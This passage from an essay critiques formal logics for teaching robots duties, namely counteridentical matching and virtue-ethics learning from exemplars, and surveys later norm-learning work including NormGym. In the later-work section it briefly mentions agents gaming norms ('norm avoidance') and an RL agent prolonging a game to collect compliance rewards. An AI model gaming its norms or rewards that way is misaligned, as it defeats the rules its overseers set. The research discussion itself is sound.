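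The example also conflicts with two properties that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord attribute to their system. One is that φ ↪ ψ and φ ↪ χ yield φ ↪ (ψ ∧ χ). In this example, it would follow that N3, if it were N1, would both give and not give the medicine. The rule cannot prove this, because no consistent set of facts proves a contradiction.

The other property is that the same two premises yield (φ ∧ ψ) ↪ χ. That would give "If N3 were N1 and gave the medicine, it would not give the medicine," which the rule cannot prove either. The printed proof shows that Γ as a whole refutes φ and wrongly treats this as incompatible with a part of Γ being consistent with φ. In most counterfactuals the known facts do refute φ, which is why the reasoner discards some of those facts.

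If a designer tries to avoid the conflict by building the robots' distinctness into the logic, so that it can't be discarded, then n3 = n1 is inconsistent by itself and the first case of the rule applies. Every sentence that begins "If N3 were N1" becomes provable, including the one about the lethal dose. Combining Stalnaker and Lewis with Kripke gives the same result, but uses possible worlds to reach it.

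Kocurek's pairs are also a problem for the logic. It has only one identity sign, so "were" and "were identical to" get the same formula. Since n3 = n1 and n1 = n3 are equivalent, "if N3 were N1" and "if N1 were N3" have the same consequences. Suppose a damaged N3 tells N1, "If I were you, I would repair me." The natural formula for the "then" part is Repairs(n3, n3), which is also the formula for "I would repair myself". Writing Repairs(n1, n3) instead doesn't help, because if n3 = n1, the names are interchangeable and the two formulas are equivalent.

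### Which facts carry over

English speakers also draw opposite conclusions from "if I were you". In Kauf's example, someone who loves heights advises a friend who fears them about an invitation to go skydiving. The speaker says "if *I* were you, I'd totally go", then adds "if I were *you*, I probably wouldn't". Listeners don't hear a contradiction, because the speaker first imagines being in the friend's situation while still loving heights, and then imagines having the friend's fear as well. Some languages use different forms for these two meanings. Polish speakers give advice with a phrase that literally means "on your spot" and reserve "if I were you" for the fuller identification.

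The two conclusions about N3 may therefore both be legitimate readings, but the lab's rule has no equivalent of the stress or context that lets a listener choose between them. A designer also cannot simply copy the usual reading of advice, because someone who advises with "if I were you" normally puts their own values into the listener's situation. The lab wants N3 to put N1's values into N3's own situation, with N3's patient in front of it.

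Grammar may help a little. McHugh (2026), in *Change the Subject*, shows that people interpreting a counterfactual tend to vary the subject of the "if" part and hold the object fixed where they can. "If New York City were in Georgia, it would be in the South" sounds true, but the logically equivalent "if Georgia included New York City" doesn't lead to the same conclusion, because people imagine a larger Georgia. McHugh sets counteridenticals aside, but if the tendency applied to "if N3 were N1", it would favour keeping Gives(n1) and discarding ¬Gives(n3). That is the answer the lab wants, but the same tendency gives the wrong answer for the blue dress, where Ann is the subject and her taste has to stay the same. McHugh also points out that the tendency doesn't determine which of the subject's properties should change.

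A designer could instead introduce a third name, c, for an imagined agent with N1's principles and N3's patient. This resembles Lewis's shared counterpart and Kauf's imagined buyer, but it needs neither possible worlds nor the false premise n3 = n1. It would also distinguish "me", as in Repairs(c, n3), from "myself", as in Repairs(c, c). The designer would still have to list what c takes from each robot.

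Choosing that list is the unsolved step, and it brings back Meehl's question of which properties count. Bringsjord and colleagues describe Meehl's approach, a modified model of possible worlds with rules for excluding some properties, in a single sentence and don't build on it. They consider Feldman's classification of ethics "a fitting answer", but the classification only labels the sentence. Neither the formula with match nor the later counterfactual rule includes it, so a prover can't use it to decide which facts to keep. The classification would also have to separate N1's principles from everything else that might explain why N1 gave the medicine, such as its post on the ward or an order from its user.

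## Can a machine learn its duties by following a good example?

Bringsjord et al. hope that machines can learn what they ought to do from "morally upright colleagues". In their demonstration, however, a robot may follow any colleague that passes the match test, which checks for contradictions between beliefs but not for moral uprightness.

### What match lets through

Suppose a new hospital robot has no beliefs about ethics and agrees with the other robots about the facts. It contradicts none of them, so it matches them all, including N1, which never kills, and N2, which performs euthanasia. A user can then give it a duty to hand a patient medicine by mentioning N1, or a duty to administer a lethal dose to the same patient by mentioning N2.

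Two robots' principles can match even if they are bad. For example, two debt-collecting robots might share a principle that permits frightening people into paying. When a user tells the first, "If you were the other robot, you would have threatened her with prison," the first robot acquires a duty to make the threat because their principles match.

Match can also exclude a good teacher, so learning from like-minded agents is a good policy only for an agent whose beliefs are already good. Suppose a nurse robot wrongly believes that robots are never obliged to tell patients their diagnosis, while an experienced colleague believes that robots are obliged to tell any patient who asks. The beliefs contradict each other, so the nurse robot ignores the colleague who could correct it.

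Disagreements about facts have the same effect. If the colleague knows that a patient is allergic to penicillin and the learner believes she isn't, the two don't match, so the learner can't follow the colleague's example of withholding the drug.

Finally, match tests only an agent's beliefs, although AAIA1 earned its praise by its actions. A robot with excellent principles would therefore pass even if it behaved terribly. The lab knew that beliefs and actions can differ, since it had used the same calculus in 2014 to model akrasia, or giving in to temptation against one's own moral principles.

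One defence of match is that it may be meant to protect the learner rather than to certify the teacher. Without some test, anyone could make N3 give a lethal dose by naming a robot that would give one. A machine that takes instructions in English needs this protection, and N3 does refuse to imitate N2.

But the protection depends on the learner's own principles, so it works best for a robot that already has correct beliefs about the matter in question and therefore has the least to learn. Such a robot could protect itself more directly by checking the proposed action against its principles. If it believed that killing was forbidden, this check would stop a lethal dose even when the user falsely attributed the dose to N1, a case that match misses.

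### Learning from agents one admires

*Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh, 2018) describes another way for agents to learn from each other. The method uses the deontic cognitive event calculus but no counteridenticals, and the learner chooses its own role models.

They start from virtue ethics, the family of theories on which the best action is the one that a virtuous person would perform. They don't claim that it is the best theory for machines, but they suggest that people might find a robot with stable, consistent traits easier to understand and predict. Other ethical theories judge an action by its consequences or by whether it breaks a rule. Researchers had formalized both approaches extensively, but had done little with virtue ethics.

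The RAIR Lab formalizes a theory by the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, who compares moral words to words like "water". People can use "water" correctly without knowing its chemistry because they can point to it. Similarly, they can learn what "honesty" means by pointing to honest people. They identify such people, called exemplars, through admiration, and then study them to learn their traits. Berberich and Diepold (2018), in *The Virtuous Machine*, also proposed that machines could acquire human values by imitating moral exemplars.

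The formal version begins with a function μ that gives every state of the world a utility, a number for how good it is at a given time. The utility of an event e at time t, written ν(e, t), adds up the utilities of the states that the event begins and subtracts those of the states that it ends, for every moment up to some horizon H:

ν(e, t) = Σ (y = t+1 to H) [Σ μ(f, y) for each state f that e begins − Σ μ(f, y) for each state f that e ends]

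For example, suppose a painkiller begins a state of comfort worth 3 per hour and ends a state of alertness worth 1 per hour. Giving the painkiller has a utility of 4 × (3 − 1) = 8 over four hours.

Agent a admires agent b's action α when a is pleased and believes that b is someone else, that b has performed α, and that the action's utility is positive:

holds(admires(a, b, α), t) ↔ Θ(a, t′) ∧ B(a, t, a ≠ b ∧ t′ < t ∧ happens(action(b, α), t′) ∧ ν(action(b, α), t) > 0)

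Θ(a, t′) means that a is pleased at the earlier time t′. The paper leaves Θ undefined, following a psychological model of emotions popular among computer scientists.

An agent e is an exemplar for a learner l if l has admired e at least n times, possibly for different actions. The text gives the threshold as "n times or more", but the printed formula uses a symbol that usually means "exactly n". Under that reading, e would stop being an exemplar the next time l admired it.

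A trait is a pair ⟨σ, α⟩, where σ is a type of situation and α a type of action. An agent has the trait if it performs actions of type α in at least m situations and σ generalizes those situations. One way to generalize is anti-unification, which replaces the parts that differ with a variable. It turns "talking with Jack" and "talking with Jill" into "talking with x". If an agent is truthful in both situations, the trait is being truthful when talking with anyone.

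The learner then takes on any trait that it believes an exemplar has. From that point on, the trait governs its behaviour:

LearnTrait(l, ⟨σ, α⟩, t) → (σ → happens(action(l, α), t))

The formula means that the learner performs the action whenever the situation arises. It contains no obligation operator, so the learner acquires a habit rather than a duty, although a designer could add the duty.

The condition for taking on a trait is too broad because it covers all of an exemplar's traits, not just the admirable ones. If the learner admires a nurse robot for its gentleness, but that robot always enters rooms without knocking, the learner will pick up both traits.

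The definition of a trait has a similar problem, since it counts how often an agent performs an action but not how often it does something else. A seller who tells the truth three times and lies three hundred times has both honesty and dishonesty as traits when m is 3. *One Formalization of Virtue Ethics via Learning* (2018), the first draft by Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh, required the agent to perform the action in "a large fraction" of the situations and required an admirable action to have no bad effects. The later version drops both conditions. Without the second, a learner can admire a nurse for giving a painful vaccination, but also a thief whose theft does slightly more good than harm.

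### The honest seller

Both versions use a market seller as their example. In the draft, an observer sees a seller say "broken" about a broken item and "unbroken" about an unbroken one. Generalizing gives the trait

⟨holds(x, t), happens(utter(x), t)⟩

or "if x is true, say x". The authors mean that a seller should always report the condition of the goods correctly. Taken literally, the trait would have the learner announce every truth there is.

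The later version adds two restrictions. Agent a has a new item and an old one, and answers accurately when someone asks about them. Agent d watches, regards a as an exemplar, and learns:

⟨B(d, t, holds(x, t) ∧ ν(utter(x), t) > 0), utter(x)⟩

Now d says x only if it believes x is true and that saying so has positive utility. When asked about an old item u, which a never discussed, d answers that u is old. The lab's prover took 3.6 seconds to derive this answer. This is the only simulation Govindarajulu and colleagues report. It covers only the later steps of the theory, because they supply the fact that a is an exemplar instead of having d infer it from repeated admiration.

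The condition about utility also changes what d has learned. Suppose the robot calculates that telling a customer the truth about a faulty heater would do more harm than good. The trait then gives d no reason to tell the truth, although many people would expect an honest seller to tell it anyway. The paper criticizes philosopher Thomas Hurka's earlier theory of virtue because nobody had shown that it differs from theories that judge actions by good and bad states of affairs. The same criticism could be made of the paper's own theory, since both admiration and this example of honesty depend on the utilities of states.

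They go on to define virtue itself. A person is n-virtuous if at least n agents regard that person as an exemplar. According to the text, an n-virtue is a trait that at least n virtuous agents possess, but the formula leaves out the word "virtuous":

G_n(τ) ↔ ∃≥n a: Trait(τ, a)

If three sellers habitually lie about their goods, lying about goods is a 3-virtue. The repair is to require that each of the n agents also be virtuous:

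G_n(τ) ↔ ∃≥n a: (V_n(a) ∧ Trait(τ, a))

Here V_n(a) means that a is n-virtuous. The repaired formula still counts any harmless quirk as a virtue if enough virtuous agents share it. It also makes virtue depend on who the admirers are, so in a market full of swindlers who highly value successful fraud, the best swindler would count as virtuous.

### How the two methods compare

In the 2016 demonstration, the user names the role model and the robot can only accept or refuse. In the 2018 theory, the learner selects role models by their conduct, which is closer to the original story about AAIA1. Selecting by conduct also gives a mistaken learner a chance to improve. The nurse robot with the wrong principle about diagnoses could still admire its colleague for telling patients the truth, as long as it valued the results, and then adopt the colleague's habit. But the 2018 theory has no equivalent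 of match, so a learner adopts an exemplar's trait even if the trait violates the learner's own principles.

The methods also differ in how far a learner generalizes from an example. In the demonstration, N3 gives one patient one dose of medicine but adds no principle to its beliefs, so it would need another instruction for the next patient. Agent d learns a general trait from two observations and applies it to a new item, but it risks generalizing too far. For example, a robot that sees an exemplar answer three doctors truthfully might conclude that it should also answer a stranger who asks for a patient's address.

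Both learners start with values. N3 needs principles to compare with those of other robots, and agent d needs utilities to decide what to admire. If d's utilities rated suffering as good, it would admire cruelty and copy it. Govindarajulu and colleagues' open questions include where the utilities come from and how to handle uncertainty. Until someone answers the first question, engineers must supply a good part of the machine's ethics before it can learn the rest from others.

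### Later work

No later work by the lab on counteridenticals has turned up. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu returned to the older strategy in a joint position paper, Nallur, Dennis and colleagues' *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics*. Their part has four steps: choose an ethical theory and formalize it, automate the reasoning with a theorem prover, build that reasoning into the machine's operating system, and install the result in a machine. The theory can be virtue ethics, but none of the steps has the machine learn by watching upright colleagues. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu also write that a computing machine cannot "genuinely learn" principles such as the doctrine of double effect. That is hard to reconcile with the 2016 hope that machines could quickly learn their duties, unless learning a particular duty is much easier than learning a principle.

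Other researchers have combined explicit norms with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) express the agent's task as a reward and its duties in a deontic logic. In one test, a robot on a small grid had to have at least a 0.85 probability of reaching a goal without first entering a hazard. Their algorithm starts with behaviour that satisfies the constraint and allows only changes after which the behaviour still satisfies it. They prove that the algorithm reaches a solution that no single permitted change can improve, though a better one may exist. On this task, it found the best solution in at most 42 of 100 runs, even with some random exploration.

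Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, extend a related method to neural networks and demonstrate it in Pac-Man. They punish violations instead of rewarding compliance, because an agent rewarded for compliance may prolong the game to collect more rewards. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, adds advisers that argue on behalf of different stakeholders about which norms apply, and warns of "norm avoidance", in which an agent games its norms much as other agents game their rewards.

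In these systems the norms come from people, as in the lab's older method. *NormGym* (2026), by Li, Zhang and colleagues, is a closer test of the 2016 hope. An agent joins a simulated community and has to work out a hidden norm from the behaviour of others. The 50 norms are arbitrary rules, such as which door to use or how to queue, so an agent can't rely on what it already knows about manners. Anyone who breaks the norm gets a red X that everybody can see. After 200 steps, the agent has to complete new tasks without any violations.

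Claude Opus 5 had the highest success rate, 55.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 44.0% of the time, but 90.7% when the researchers gave it the norm, so its main difficulty was identifying the norm. The models learned most from their own violations, less from those of others, and hardly anything from watching others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly inferred that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It saw 173 moves that broke this supposed rule go unpunished, and abandoned the rule only after receiving a penalty itself.

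This is a poor result for learning by good example, although arbitrary norms make the task harder than it might be in a hospital, where a model could infer the reasons for a colleague's actions. It also points to a gap in the 2018 theory, in which the lab formalized admiration but not contempt, which Zagzebski treats as also basic. The lab's learner therefore learns nothing from seeing others do wrong.

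The models did better at distinguishing norms from habits. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an extra, irrelevant habit. The model never identified the habit as the norm, and its success rate stayed at 100% for six of the eight. A learner using the lab's adoption rule would have copied the habit from any exemplar that had it.

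Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to choose permissible actions and to judge the actions of others. This raised its success rate on unfamiliar norms from 0% to only 13.7%, and the model still almost never revised its beliefs after watching other agents.
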